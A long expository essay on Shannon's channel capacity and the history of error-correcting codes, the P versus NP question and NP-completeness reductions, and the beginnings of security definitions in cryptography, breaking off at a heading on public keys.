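The obvious code uses two binary digits for every letter. The code A = 0, B = 10, C = 110, D = 111 uses 1.75 on average, and the receiver can still tell where each letter ends. No code for this source has a lower average. For other sources, a sender can get the average as close to the entropy as desired by encoding long blocks of symbols together.

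Shannon listed three properties that a measure of uncertainty should have. It should change smoothly with the probabilities, increase with the number of equally likely options, and give the same total if someone splits a choice into two successive choices. He proved that only this formula has all three, apart from the choice of unit, but added that his theory did not need the proof. Unlike Turing, who had defended his definition by analysing how a clerk calculates, Shannon said that the real justification for his definitions would be the results that followed from them.

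### Mutual information and capacity

Suppose a line carries 1,000 binary digits per second and flips 1% of them at random. Shannon used an extreme case to reject the natural guess that 990 bits of information get through each second. If the line flipped half the digits, the same reasoning would give 500 bits per second, yet the receiver could do just as well by ignoring the line and tossing a coin.

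The guess fails because the receiver does not know which digits are wrong. Shannon therefore subtracted the uncertainty about what was sent, $X$, that remains once the receiver has seen the output, $Y$. We now call the result the mutual information:

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y).$$

When 1% of digits are flipped, the remaining uncertainty is 0.081 bits per digit, so the line conveys 919 bits per second. The line conveys no information when half the digits are flipped.

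Mutual information also depends on how the sender uses the line. Someone who only ever sends zeros conveys nothing even without noise. To get a number that belongs to the channel alone, Shannon took the maximum over all probability distributions of the input:

$$C = \max_{p(x)} I(X;Y).$$

This is the channel capacity. For a line that flips each digit independently with probability $p$, the best input uses zeros and ones equally often, and

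$$C = 1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

If $p$ is 0.11, the capacity is almost exactly 0.5 bits per digit sent.

### The coding theorem

Shannon's theorem shows that codes can make the probability of error as small as desired at any rate below $C$, but at no rate above it. These matching bounds turn capacity from a plausible definition into a fact about what any communication system can do.

On the line that flips 11% of digits, a majority vote over three copies gives a rate of 1/3 and leaves 3.4% of the message digits wrong. To get below one error in a million this way, the sender would need 25 copies of each digit, which is a rate of 0.04. By Shannon's theorem, some code achieves the same reliability at a rate of 0.49.

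To prove that such codes exist, Shannon chose them at random. Suppose the sender wants to convey 400 message digits in a block of 1,000. For each of the $2^{400}$ possible messages, she writes down a codeword of 1,000 coin tosses and gives the receiver a copy of the whole list. The receiver looks for a codeword that differs from the received block in at most 140 places. There are two ways this can fail:

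- **The line flips more than 140 digits.** It flips 110 on average, and more than 140 in only about 0.14% of blocks.
- **A wrong codeword is also within 140 places.** At most about $2^{584}$ of the $2^{1000}$ possible blocks are that close to the received one. The chance that any of the $2^{400}$ codewords lands among them by accident is therefore at most about $2^{400+584-1000} = 2^{-16}$.

So the whole message arrives correctly in more than 499 blocks out of 500. Triple repetition carries only 333 message digits in the same 1,000 digits, and about eleven of them are wrong. With longer blocks, the proportion of flipped digits gets closer to 11%, and the same argument works for any rate below 0.5. The calculation averages over all random lists, so at least one list must do at least as well as the average. Shannon noted that nearly all of them come close to the ideal.

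The other half of the theorem follows from counting. With a block of $n$ digits, the receiver can get any of $2^n$ sequences. Noise typically turns each codeword into one of about $2^{0.5n}$ sequences. The receiver can tell codewords apart reliably only if these groups hardly overlap, so there is room for about $2^n / 2^{0.5n} = 2^{0.5n}$ codewords, which is a rate of 0.5. If the sender transmits faster than capacity, the receiver's remaining uncertainty is at least as large as the excess.

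The probabilist J. L. Doob wrote in a review of Shannon's work that it was "not always clear that the author's mathematical intentions are honorable", according to Golomb, Berlekamp and colleagues in *Claude Elwood Shannon (1916–2001)*. Doob later regretted this, and others filled in the proofs along Shannon's lines. Engineers were building on the theorem in the meantime, so an exact and correct statement seems to have mattered more to them than a fully rigorous proof.

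The codes were also difficult to use in practice, because the receiver in the example has to compare each block with $2^{400}$ codewords, a number with 121 digits. Shannon admitted that, apart from trivial and special cases, nobody had an explicit description of codes that approach the ideal. He suspected that such codes were hard to find because it is hard to construct something that behaves like a random sequence.

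### Codes based on algebra

Shannon's paper did contain one efficient code, from his colleague Richard Hamming. It suits an artificial channel that corrupts at most one digit in each block of seven. Positions 3, 5, 6 and 7 carry the message, and positions 1, 2 and 4 carry checks. The check in position 4 makes the sum of positions 4, 5, 6 and 7 even. The check in position 2 does the same for positions 2, 3, 6 and 7, and the check in position 1 does it for positions 1, 3, 5 and 7. If only the sums for checks 4 and 1 come out odd, the error is in position $4+1=5$. When all eight cases (no error, or an error in one of the seven positions) are equally likely, the channel's capacity is 4/7, and the code reaches it exactly. On the line that flips 11% of digits, however, 17.5% of blocks contain two or more errors, and the code fails on all of them.

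Golomb and colleagues point out that Hamming and Marcel Golay began the theory of error-correcting codes largely independently of Shannon. For about two decades, most researchers in the field pursued a different goal from Shannon's. They tried to maximize a code's minimum distance, the smallest number of places in which any two of its codewords differ. A code with minimum distance 7 can correct any three errors.

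Irving Reed and Gustave Solomon published the most successful codes of this kind in 1960. One can think of a message as the coefficients of a polynomial, which the sender evaluates at more points than are needed to determine it. The receiver can recover the polynomial even if some values are wrong. A standard version adds 32 check symbols to 223 message symbols and corrects up to 16 wrong symbols anywhere in the block. These codes work well against bursts of errors, such as those from a scratch on a disc. NASA used Reed–Solomon codes on the Voyager mission of 1977, and they became part of the compact disc standard in 1980.

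Yet these codes did not lead to the Shannon limit. Costello and Forney (2006) give several reasons in *Channel Coding*, including that minimum distance was the wrong target. Minimum distance determines how many errors a code can correct in the worst case, while capacity depends on the errors that noise typically produces. In a typical code of rate one half whose check digits are sums of randomly chosen message digits, some codewords differ in only about 11% of places, so the code is guaranteed to correct errors in only about 5.5% of places. But it can correct nearly all patterns of errors in just under 11% of places, which is the most that capacity allows at that rate.

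### Closing the gap

Most measurements of progress concern a channel with continuous random noise, such as a radio link to a spacecraft. Its capacity is

$$C = W \log_2(1 + \mathrm{SNR})$$

bits per second, where $W$ is the bandwidth in hertz and SNR is the ratio of signal power to noise power. For any given rate, the formula shows the least power that could be enough. Engineers express the extra power that a real system needs in decibels, where 3 dB is about a factor of two. The figures below are from Costello and Forney, for error rates of about one digit in 100,000, or one in a million for the last row.

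| Date | Scheme | Gap to the Shannon limit | Power needed, relative to the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | No coding | 7.8 dB | 6.0 times |
| 1970s | NASA standard for deep space | 2.5 dB | 1.8 times |
| 1993 | Turbo codes | 0.7 dB | 1.17 times |
| 2001 | Low-density parity-check code (simulation) | 0.04 dB | 1.01 times |

The NASA standard combined a Reed–Solomon code with a convolutional code, a type Peter Elias invented in 1955. In a convolutional code, each transmitted digit depends on several recent message digits. Elias took Shannon's random codes as his model and asked how much structure he could add without making them worse on average. Receivers for his codes could also use the strength of each received signal. Rounding every signal to 0 or 1 before decoding, as the algebraic methods did, typically wastes 2 to 3 dB.

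By 1971 some researchers thought coding theory was finished. The Shannon limit should have made them doubt this, because it showed that codes could still improve by several decibels. At a workshop in Florida that year, Ned Weldon gave a talk that people remember as "coding is dead", in which he compared coding theorists to rats penned together. Irwin Jacobs responded by holding up an integrated circuit and saying that it was the future of coding. Costello and Forney think both men were partly right. The algebraic approach had reached diminishing returns, and hardware in 2006 was about a million times faster than in 1971.

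Claude Berrou, a professor of circuit design in France, came to the problem from outside coding theory. He was studying how to put an existing decoder on a chip when he wondered whether feedback could improve its output, as in an amplifier. The turbo codes that he presented with Alain Glavieux and Punya Thitimajshima in 1993 encode the same message twice with simple codes, the second time after shuffling the digits. Two decoders then take turns estimating how likely each digit is to be a 1. Each passes on only the new information it has computed, so that the other does not count the same evidence twice. Turbo codes have a poor minimum distance, so they would have looked unpromising by the standards of algebraic coding.

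Many experts assumed there was a 3 dB mistake in the work, but other laboratories confirmed the result within a year. Because the limit was known, everyone could see at once how remarkable the claim was. They could test it with only a simulation, without having to trust the original report or understand why the method worked.

The limit was less useful as a guide to which codes to study. In the early 1960s Robert Gallager, a student of Elias, invented low-density parity-check codes, in which each check covers only a few digits. The decoder repeatedly passes probabilities between the digits and the checks. These codes were too complex for the computers of the time, but that doesn't explain why almost everyone ignored them until the mid-1990s, which Costello and Forney also find hard to explain. David MacKay and Daniel Spielman then independently rediscovered codes of this kind. In 2001 Sae-Young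 Chung and colleagues designed one whose theoretical performance limit, for extremely long blocks, is within 0.0045 dB of Shannon's limit. The 0.04 dB in the table is from a simulation of a related code with blocks of ten million digits.

These codes came very close to capacity in practice, but in 2006 the only proof that they can get arbitrarily close was for channels that erase digits without altering any. Erdal Arıkan's polar codes of 2009 were the first explicit and efficient codes with such a proof for a much wider class of channels, including the one that flips 11% of digits. The idea is easiest to see with a channel that erases half of the digits. To send $u_1$ and $u_2$, the sender transmits $u_1+u_2$ (counting $1+1$ as 0) and $u_2$. The receiver needs both transmitted digits to work out $u_1$, so this fails 75% of the time. Once $u_1$ is known, either digit is enough to find $u_2$,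 so this fails only 25% of the time. Combining two such pairs in the same way gives four positions with failure rates of about 94%, 56%, 44% and 6%. After many rounds, nearly every position is either almost perfect or almost useless, and the proportion of good ones approaches the capacity. The sender puts the message in the good positions and fixed digits in the rest.

According to *Challenges and some new directions in channel coding* (2015), turbo and low-density parity-check codes effectively solved the capacity problem for simple channels with one sender and one receiver. Phones on 5G networks now use low-density codes for data and polar codes for control signals.

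### What capacity leaves out

Capacity is a limit for unlimited block lengths, so it doesn't account for delay. A receiver has to wait for a whole block before decoding it, and ten million digits is too long to wait in a phone call. Effros and Poor describe more recent work on the best rate for a fixed block length. In 2010 Yury Polyanskiy, Vincent Poor and Sergio Verdú published an accurate approximation of this rate. For blocks of 1,000 digits on the line that flips 11%, with one block in a thousand allowed to fail, it gives a best rate of about 0.41. An engineer who compared a short code with the capacity of 0.5 would greatly overestimate how much the code could be improved.

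The definition also leaves out how much computation a code requires. Shannon's random codes and Arıkan's polar codes both reach capacity, but only the polar codes come with efficient encoding and decoding algorithms. Even for efficient codes, the 2015 survey warns that "implementable does not necessarily mean practical".

The limit also applies to a model of a channel, and people can sometimes change the channel. Telephone modems reached 28,800 bits per second in 1994 with elaborate coding, near the limit for an ordinary analogue line. A 1998 standard allowed higher speeds without any coding by letting users send data directly over the digital network that telephone companies had built behind those lines.

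Shannon's formula for the capacity of a channel with one sender and one receiver has not been extended to networks in general. In one simple example, two people each send a 0 or a 1 at the same time, and both receive the product of the two digits. Someone who sends a 1 learns what the other person sent, while someone who sends a 0 learns nothing. Shannon studied two-way channels like this around 1960. Golomb and colleagues reported in 2002 that nobody knew which pairs of rates are achievable on this one, and Effros and Poor wrote in 2017 that the capacity of most networks of noiseless links is still incompletely understood. The definition of capacity extends easily to these cases, but nobody has found a formula for calculating it that is comparable to the maximum of mutual information.

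### "The Bandwagon"

By the mid-1950s, people were applying information theory to biology, psychology, linguistics, economics and the theory of organizations. In 1955 the chairman of the radio engineers' information theory group asked in an editorial whether the group should follow them. Shannon (1956) replied with a single page, *The Bandwagon*. He thought the theory had been "sold, if not oversold", and that its sudden popularity could collapse once people realized that a few exciting words like "information" and "entropy" do not solve every problem.

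Shannon argued that the core of information theory is a branch of mathematics, and that its results are aimed in a specific direction that may not be relevant to psychology or economics. He expected many of its concepts to prove useful in other fields, but only after slow work with hypotheses and experiments. For example, if a person sometimes behaves like an ideal decoder, that is an experimental fact that researchers have to test in many situations. He also asked his own field to publish fewer and better papers.

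In the same year, John Kelly, a colleague at Bell Labs, soundly applied the theory to gambling. He considered a gambler who bets at even odds on a series of coin tosses and receives tips over a noisy line. If the tips are right 89% of the time, the gambler's money grows fastest in the long run when he stakes 78% of it on each toss. It then grows by an average factor of $2^{0.5}$, or about 1.41, per bet, and the exponent is the capacity of a line that flips 11% of its digits. Kelly didn't have to rely on an analogy between gambling and communication, because he proved that capacity and growth rate are the same quantity in this setting.

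## P versus NP and the use of reductions

Turing's definition of an algorithm covers whatever a machine can compute eventually, even if that takes longer than the age of the universe. In the 1960s computer scientists began looking for a definition of the computations that finish in a reasonable time. Their work led to the P versus NP question, which is still open after more than fifty years, and to a method for showing that thousands of practical problems are either all easy or all hard.

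### Finding and checking

Suppose we want to know whether some of the numbers 14, 23, 31, 38, 47 and 52 add up to 108. We could try all 64 selections, but confirming a proposed answer, such as 23, 38 and 47, takes only two additions. With a hundred numbers, there are about $10^{30}$ selections to try, while checking a proposed one takes at most 99 additions.

P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm can solve in polynomial time, which means that the number of steps is at most a fixed power of the input length $n$, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$, times a constant. NP is the class of problems for which every "yes" has a short proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. More exactly, a problem is in NP if there is a polynomial-time checker $M$ and a polynomial $p$ such that, for every input $x$,

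$$\text{the answer for } x \text{ is yes} \iff M(x,w) \text{ accepts for some } w \text{ of length at most } p(|x|).$$

In the example, $w$ is the list of chosen numbers. Every problem in P is also in NP, because the checker can ignore $w$ and solve the problem itself. The P versus NP question is whether the two classes are the same, and most computer scientists believe they are not.

Restricting the question to yes-or-no problems loses little. If we had a fast algorithm to decide whether a suitable selection exists, we could use it to check whether one exists that includes the first number, include or exclude that number accordingly, and then, with that choice fixed, go on to the second. After a hundred checks we would have the selection.

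Whether an algorithm takes polynomial or exponential time is a rough guide to whether it is practical. For $n=100$, a computer that does a billion steps per second finishes $n^3$ steps in a millisecond, but needs about 40 trillion years for $2^n$. Aaronson (2017), in *P ?= NP*, gives two further reasons for drawing the line at polynomial time. If a program runs a fixed number of polynomial-time algorithms one after another, each on the output of the last, the program still takes polynomial time. The class P also stays the same across ordinary models of a computer, although the exact number of steps changes.

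### From Gödel's letter to Karp's list

The letter *Kurt Gödel to John von Neumann* (1956) came close to stating the P versus NP question. Gödel considered a machine that decides whether a formula of logic has a proof of $n$ symbols, and asked how fast the number of steps must grow with $n$. If it grew only like $n$ or $n^2$, he wrote, machines could do mathematicians' work on yes-or-no questions, apart from choosing the axioms. Unlike most experts today, he thought such slow growth entirely possible. A year earlier, John Nash had sent the US National Security Agency a conjecture in the opposite direction, that for almost all sufficiently complex ciphers, the work of finding the key grows exponentially with the key's length. He did not expect anyone to prove it.

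Neither letter could have shaped the early field. Urquhart reports in *Von Neumann, Gödel and complexity theory* that Gödel's letter came to light only around 1989.

Jack Edmonds publicly made the case for polynomial time in 1965. He had found a fast algorithm for maximum matching, the problem of forming as many pairs as possible when only certain pairs are allowed. An obvious algorithm, trying every way of pairing, already existed, so Edmonds added a digression to explain why his algorithm was a mathematical result. *The History and Status of the P versus NP Question* (Sipser, 1992) reprints this digression. Mathematicians usually asked only whether a finite procedure exists, and Edmonds wanted them to ask whether a "good" one does, meaning one whose difficulty grows only algebraically. He did not formalize this idea himself, but he pointed out that doing so would let people describe the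 search for good algorithms as a set of concrete conjectures.

Others gave reasons to trust the definition. Alan Cobham noted in 1964 that different kinds of computing machine all seemed to give the same class, much as different definitions of an algorithm had agreed in the 1930s. Michael Rabin gave a more pragmatic reason in 1966, which was that every algorithm he knew took either at most about $n^4$ steps or at least $2^n$, so none was a borderline case.

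Soviet researchers called brute-force search *perebor*. In 1959 Sergei Yablonski claimed to have proved that finding the smallest circuit that computes a given function requires it. Sipser observes that the main theorem of Yablonski's paper does not mention algorithms, so it could not have established this in the modern sense. Similarly, nobody could have proved that Hilbert's tenth problem has no algorithmic solution before 1936, when algorithms were first formally defined.

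In 1971 Stephen Cook proved in *The Complexity of Theorem-Proving Procedures* that every problem in NP reduces to one problem about logical formulas. In 1972 Richard Karp showed that 21 familiar problems are as hard as Cook's, including the selection problem above, colouring a network so that neighbours differ, and finding a round trip that visits every point of a network once. Leonid Levin independently found much the same result as Cook in the Soviet Union and published it in 1973.

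### One problem that stands for all of NP

The usual starting point today is a problem called 3-SAT. Its input is a formula whose variables can each be true or false. A literal is a variable $x$ or its negation $\lnot x$. A clause joins up to three literals with "or", and the formula joins its clauses with "and". The problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true.

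3-SAT is NP-complete, which means that it is in NP and that every problem in NP reduces to it in polynomial time. The proof uses the one thing that all problems in NP share, a fast checker. An engineer can turn the checker for a given input into a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that takes $w$ and outputs 1 if the checker accepts. The number of gates is polynomial because the checker runs for only polynomially many steps. We then introduce a variable for every gate and write clauses that force it to have the right value. If $c$ is the output of an AND gate with inputs $a$ and $b$, the clauses are

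$$(a \lor \lnot c) \land (b \lor \lnot c) \land (\lnot a \lor \lnot b \lor c).$$

A final clause requires the circuit's output to be 1. Some assignment satisfies the whole formula exactly when some $w$ makes the checker accept.

A polynomial-time algorithm for 3-SAT would give one for every problem in NP. The proof of this had to cover all of NP at once, but later proofs of NP-completeness are much easier, because they only have to reduce 3-SAT (or any other NP-complete problem) to the new problem.

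### A reduction from start to finish

A graph is a set of points, called vertices, some pairs of which are joined by edges. An independent set is a group of vertices with no edge between any two of them. The independent set problem is to decide, given a graph and a number $k$, whether the graph has an independent set of $k$ vertices. A school that wants to hold $k$ exams at the same time faces this problem, with exams as the vertices and an edge between any two exams that have a student in common.

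We can reduce 3-SAT to it. Start with the formula

$$(x \lor y \lor z) \land (\lnot x \lor \lnot y \lor z) \land (\lnot x \lor y \lor \lnot z).$$

1. For each clause, draw a triangle whose three vertices are the clause's literals. This gives nine vertices, and we can write $x_1$ for the $x$ in the first clause, $\lnot x_2$ for the $\lnot x$ in the second, and so on.
2. Draw an edge between any two vertices that contradict each other. There are six of these edges: $x_1$ to $\lnot x_2$, $x_1$ to $\lnot x_3$, $y_1$ to $\lnot y_2$, $y_3$ to $\lnot y_2$, $z_1$ to $\lnot z_3$, and $z_2$ to $\lnot z_3$.
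3. Set $k$ to the number of clauses, which is 3.

The claim is that the graph has an independent set of $k$ vertices exactly when some assignment satisfies the formula.

Suppose first that an assignment satisfies the formula. Every clause then has at least one true literal, so we can pick one from each. Their vertices lie in different triangles, so no triangle edge joins them. The chosen literals are all true, so no two contradict each other. For example, if $x$, $y$ and $z$ are all true, we can pick $x_1$, $z_2$ and $y_3$.

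Now suppose the graph has an independent set of $k$ vertices. It contains at most one vertex from each triangle, because the vertices of a triangle are all joined. There are only $k$ triangles, so the set contains exactly one vertex from each. It never contains both a variable and its negation, so we can make all the chosen literals true at once and give any remaining variables any value. Every clause then has a true literal. For the independent set $y_1$, $\lnot x_2$, $\lnot x_3$, for example, we make $y$ true and $x$ false, and $z$ can be either.

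The reduction needs both halves of the proof. Without the second, the graph might have a large independent set even though no assignment satisfies the formula, and an algorithm for independent sets would then give the wrong answer about 3-SAT.

The construction is also fast. A formula with $m$ clauses gives at most $3m$ vertices, and a program can find all the contradictions by comparing every pair of vertices. So a polynomial-time algorithm for independent set would solve 3-SAT, and therefore every other problem in NP, in polynomial time. Independent set is also in NP, because anyone can check a proposed set by looking for edges between its vertices. This makes it NP-complete.

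### What completeness changed for researchers

Before 1971, someone who failed to find a fast way to schedule exams learned nothing from someone else's failure to plan delivery routes. Aaronson describes a seemingly random assortment of hard problems that nobody could compare. Reductions showed that a fast algorithm for any one of these problems would solve them all, so each failure became evidence about whether P equals NP.

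Researchers could also publish a new kind of result, a proof that a particular problem is NP-complete. In 1979 Michael Garey and David Johnson published a book that listed hundreds of such problems. It opens with cartoons of an employee who can't find an efficient algorithm for his boss or prove that none exists, but can point to a long line of famous people who couldn't find one either. A proof of NP-completeness was useful in practice because it gave people a reason to stop looking for an algorithm that is fast and exact on every input and to try special cases or approximate answers instead. Other researchers could check such a proof in an afternoon, so a student could make a definite contribution while P versus NP stayed open, which was not true of most of Hilbert's problems.

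Some problems in NP have not been shown to be either in P or NP-complete. One is graph isomorphism, the problem of deciding whether two graphs are the same apart from the labels on their vertices. Edmonds had named it as a problem with only exponential algorithms known. László Babai has since found an algorithm that takes about $n^{(\log n)^c}$ steps on graphs with $n$ vertices, for some constant $c$, which is only a little more than polynomial. Richard Ladner proved in 1975 that if P and NP differ, some problems in NP are neither in P nor NP-complete.

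NP-completeness also has positive uses. A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing why. In the early 1980s only a few special examples were known, and it was unclear whether they were more than a curiosity. *On the works of Avi Wigderson* (Barak, Kalai and colleagues, 2024) explains that Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Wigderson then designed a zero-knowledge proof that a graph can be coloured with three colours. Because this problem is NP-complete, reductions extended their method to every problem in NP, under standard cryptographic assumptions.

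Once researchers knew that many exact problems were probably out of reach, they asked how close to an exact answer a fast algorithm could get. In a 3-SAT formula whose clauses each contain three different variables, a random assignment fails to satisfy a given clause one time in eight, so on average it satisfies 7/8 of them. By the PCP theorem of 1992, one can rewrite any proof for an NP problem so that a checker who reads only a fixed number of its digits, chosen at random, will probably catch a false one. Building on this theorem, Johan Håstad proved in 1997 that unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a fraction above 7/8 by any fixed margin, even for formulas where some assignment satisfies every clause. The fraction that algorithms can achieve therefore matches the limit on what they can achieve, as in Shannon's work, but the limit here depends on the unproved conjecture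 that P ≠ NP.

Average-case hardness has been harder to study than worst-case hardness. NP-completeness concerns the worst inputs, and typical ones can be much easier. Random 3-SAT formulas are almost always satisfiable when they have few clauses per variable and almost never satisfiable when they have many. The hard ones cluster around 4.27 clauses per variable, but Aaronson notes that the survey propagation algorithm solves random formulas quickly even very close to that point. Reductions are little help here because they can turn a random formula into a graph full of triangles, which looks nothing like a random graph. For some problems in NP, such as the discrete logarithm, researchers have proved that if the worst inputs are hard, typical ones are too. Nobody has proved this for an NP-complete problem, although encryption relies on keys that are hard to find in typical cases.

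We can't judge from Gödel's letter how much of this activity the precise question caused, because almost nobody read it. Edmonds's 1965 papers are a better comparison. They already contained the idea of a good algorithm and something close to the idea of NP, which he described in terms of a supervisor who can easily verify an answer that his assistant worked himself to death to find. But they lacked a way to connect one hard problem to another. The great wave of hardness results began only after Cook and Karp provided this, which suggests that completeness did more to organize the field than the definition of P did. But computer science was also growing quickly in those years, and at least two people found the theorem independently, so the field was probably ready for it.

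### Progress on an unsolved problem

Proving that P and NP differ means showing that some problem in NP has no fast algorithm. Many researchers have tried to do this with circuits. Every problem in P has circuits with polynomially many gates, so it would be enough to show that some problem in NP needs more.

Shannon proved in 1949 that almost every function of $n$ binary inputs needs about $2^n/n$ gates, because there are $2^{2^n}$ such functions and far fewer small circuits. Like his argument for random codes, the proof does not produce a single example. The known lower bounds for specific functions in NP are tiny by comparison. Norbert Blum proved a bound of about $3n$ gates in 1984, and by 2022 the record had risen to about $3.1n$.

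Researchers have done much better with restricted circuits. In the early 1980s Miklós Ajtai, and independently Merrick Furst, James Saxe and Michael Sipser, studied circuits with a fixed number of layers, whose AND and OR gates can have any number of inputs. They proved that such circuits need more than polynomially many gates to decide whether the number of 1s in the input is odd. One proof fixes most of the inputs at random. A large AND gate then almost certainly receives a 0, and a large OR gate a 1, which makes the gate's output constant. After a few rounds little of the circuit remains, but the answer still depends on every unfixed input.

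In 1985 Alexander Razborov, then a graduate student, proved a similar bound for circuits without NOT gates on the problem of finding large cliques (groups of vertices that are all joined to each other), which is NP-complete. For some months this looked like a possible route to P ≠ NP, which would follow from a proof that NOT gates never save much when a problem can be solved without them. Razborov then showed that they can save a lot, because circuits without NOT gates also need to be very large for matching, the problem Edmonds had solved efficiently twenty years earlier.

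Complexity theorists have also proved three barrier results about P versus NP.

- **Relativization (1975).** Suppose every machine can consult an "oracle" that instantly answers any question about some fixed set. Turing's argument about the halting problem, and most others that simulate one machine on another, work equally well with any oracle. Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay found one oracle that makes P equal to NP and another that makes them different, so no argument of this kind can decide between the two.
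- **Natural proofs (1993).** Razborov and Steven Rudich noticed that most proofs about restricted circuits also provide an efficient test that recognizes a random function as hard. If strong enough encryption exists, small circuits can compute functions that no such test can tell from random ones. A proof of this type against general circuits would therefore break the encryption.
- **Algebrization (2008).** Around 1990 researchers got past the first barrier, in work on interactive proofs, by turning logical formulas into polynomials, with "$x$ and $y$" becoming $xy$ and "not $x$" becoming $1-x$. Aaronson and Wigderson proved that this technique cannot settle P versus NP either, even when combined with the older ones. Aaronson, in *Barriers to snarky blogging*, gives this as a rough description of what the barrier covers and mentions exceptions in both directions.

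The barriers have guided later work, since researchers can now check whether a new idea avoids all three. In 2010, Ryan Williams found one that does and used it to prove that certain restricted circuits cannot solve every problem in NEXP, a version of NP that allows exponential time. Even so, in *My responses to GASARCH’s P vs. NP poll*, Aaronson took the effort needed for such a modest separation as a weak hint of how much P versus NP would require.

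In a 2023 interview with Daniel Filan, Aaronson argued that this work counts as progress on P versus NP because people have solved a series of problems that any path to an answer would have to solve, although this puts no limit on how much work remains. He made the point to support a similar claim about AI, that making today's language models safer is on the path to making much more powerful systems safe.

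The argument is strongest where one result provably implies another. PSPACE is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. It contains NP, so a proof that P differs from NP would also prove that P differs from PSPACE. But such an implication does not mean that proving the smaller result will help to prove the larger one. If detecting cliques requires large circuits in general, it also requires large circuits when NOT gates are not allowed. Razborov proved the result for circuits without NOT gates, but his proof did not lead to one for general circuits. For AI alignment, no theorem even shows which smaller problems must be solved.

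In 2025, Williams proved that any computation of $t$ steps on a standard Turing machine can be redone with about $\sqrt{t \log t}$ cells of memory. The previous best bound, from 1975, was $t/\log t$. For a trillion steps, ignoring constant factors, this reduces the memory from about 25 billion cells to about 6 million. It follows that some problems solvable with $n$ cells of memory take nearly $n^2$ steps. To separate P from PSPACE, one would have to replace the square root with arbitrarily small powers of $t$.

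Williams relied on an algorithm by James Cook, Stephen Cook's son, and Ian Mertz that reuses memory already holding other data. Their algorithm solves a problem that Stephen Cook and colleagues had proposed in the hope of proving that it needs a lot of memory. Aaronson had described this kind of connection in 2017, writing that a proof of what fast algorithms can't do would require a much better understanding of what they can do.

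### Worst cases and practice

A common objection to this theory is that it predicts poorly which problems people can solve. An algorithm that takes $n^{1000}$ steps counts as efficient, while one that takes $1.0000001^n$ does not, although the second would be far faster at any realistic input size. Aaronson replies that such algorithms are rare. Most problems in P that people care about have algorithms that take $n$, $n^2$ or $n^3$ steps, and when the first algorithm for a problem is slower, later ones often improve on it. This is an observation about the problems people have studied so far, so it supports the definition much as Rabin's gap did.

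Worst-case analysis is harder to defend. Edmonds warned in 1965 that a rigid criterion could inhibit the development of useful algorithms, and his main example was the simplex method. George Dantzig had invented it in 1947 for linear programming, the problem of finding the best value of a linear quantity, such as a refinery's profit, under linear constraints. The constraints define a region with flat sides, and the method moves from corner to corner while the value improves. The number of moves is usually a few times the number of constraints. But in 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty constructed a distorted $n$-dimensional cube on which the method visits all $2^n$ corners, or about $10^{15}$ for 50 variables. In 1979 Leonid Khachiyan proved that a different algorithm, the ellipsoid method, solves linear programs in polynomial time. By worst-case analysis it was the better algorithm, but the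 simplex method remained much faster in practice.

In the early 1980s Karl Heinz Borgwardt, Stephen Smale and others proved that versions of the simplex method are fast on average for random linear programs. This was only a partial answer, because real constraints, such as a refinery's, don't look random. In 2001 Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng found a better one, called smoothed analysis. An adversary chooses the worst possible input, and then small random errors change each number slightly. They proved that one version of the simplex method takes polynomial time on average after this change, whatever input the adversary chose. A little noise is therefore likely to turn a slow input into a fast one, and real data usually contain some noise. The explanation is less convincing when many of the numbers are exact, such as zeros recording that a product doesn't use a material.

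Programs for solving 3-SAT and similar problems are a more striking case, because these problems are NP-complete. When a modern SAT solver reaches a contradiction, it identifies which earlier guesses caused it and adds a clause that rules out that combination. Engineers use these solvers to check chip designs, with formulas that can have millions of variables. No explanation for the solvers' success is widely accepted. Smoothed analysis doesn't explain it well, because random changes to a formula would destroy the structure that the solvers seem to exploit.

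The solvers also fail in ways the theory predicts. When a standard solver reports that no assignment works, the record of its run amounts to a proof in a simple system called resolution, which repeatedly combines two clauses into a third. In 1985 Armin Haken proved that resolution needs exponentially many steps to show that $n+1$ pigeons cannot each have their own hole when there are only $n$ holes. A person sees this at once by counting, but a basic solver can get stuck with a few dozen pigeons. Aaronson adds that our experience of success is biased because nobody tries the searches that look hopeless, such as searching all texts of up to a billion lines for a proof of a famous conjecture.

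## Security definitions in cryptography

Cryptographers need problems that have no fast algorithm, which other computer scientists usually regard as bad news. A cipher is useful only if the intended reader can decrypt a message quickly and nobody else can. Its users cannot directly tell whether it is secure, because a cipher that an enemy has secretly broken looks the same to them as a secure one. This is why Goldwasser, in *Mathematical Foundations of Modern Cryptography*, calls the theory of cryptography unusual among applied fields. She argues that a system without theorems that guarantee its security is in a sense worthless.

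### Ciphers before 1949

The simplest ciphers replace each letter of the alphabet with another. Codebreakers learned to defeat them by counting symbols, since the most common symbol in a long English message probably stands for E. In the sixteenth century, cryptographers responded with ciphers that use several alphabets in rotation, following a repeating keyword. The best known of these, the Vigenère cipher, was reputed to be unbreakable until Friedrich Kasiski published a general attack in 1863. He used repeated groups of symbols to find the length of the keyword. If the keyword has five letters, every fifth symbol comes from the same alphabet, so a codebreaker can count the symbols from each alphabet separately.

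Barak and colleagues describe this history as a game of cat and mouse, and mention Edgar Allan Poe's conclusion that human ingenuity can solve any cipher it can invent. Each repair dealt with the latest attack, but nobody had defined what a cipher would have to achieve to be safe from the next one.

### Perfect secrecy

Shannon supplied the first exact definition in 1949, in a companion to his paper on communication. A cipher has perfect secrecy if, for every message $m$ and every ciphertext $c$ (the encrypted text),

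$$\Pr(M = m \mid C = c) = \Pr(M = m).$$

If an eavesdropper thought there was a 70% chance that the message was "attack", she should still think so after intercepting the ciphertext.

The one-time pad meets this definition. The sender writes the message in binary and adds a random key digit by digit, counting $1+1$ as 0. For example, the message 1011 and the key 0110 give the ciphertext 1101. Every four-digit message has exactly one key that would turn it into 1101, and all keys are equally likely, so the ciphertext reveals nothing about which four-digit message was sent.

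The one-time pad needs a key as long as the message, and the key can't safely be used twice. Shannon proved that this is unavoidable for perfect secrecy. If there are fewer keys than possible messages, an eavesdropper with enough time can decrypt the ciphertext with every key and rule out any message that never appears. The pad uses the shortest key this argument allows, so perfect secrecy was a solved problem almost as soon as Shannon had stated it. But the solution was inconvenient for most purposes, because its users first had to deliver a long key secretly, which is much of the original problem.

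### Public keys

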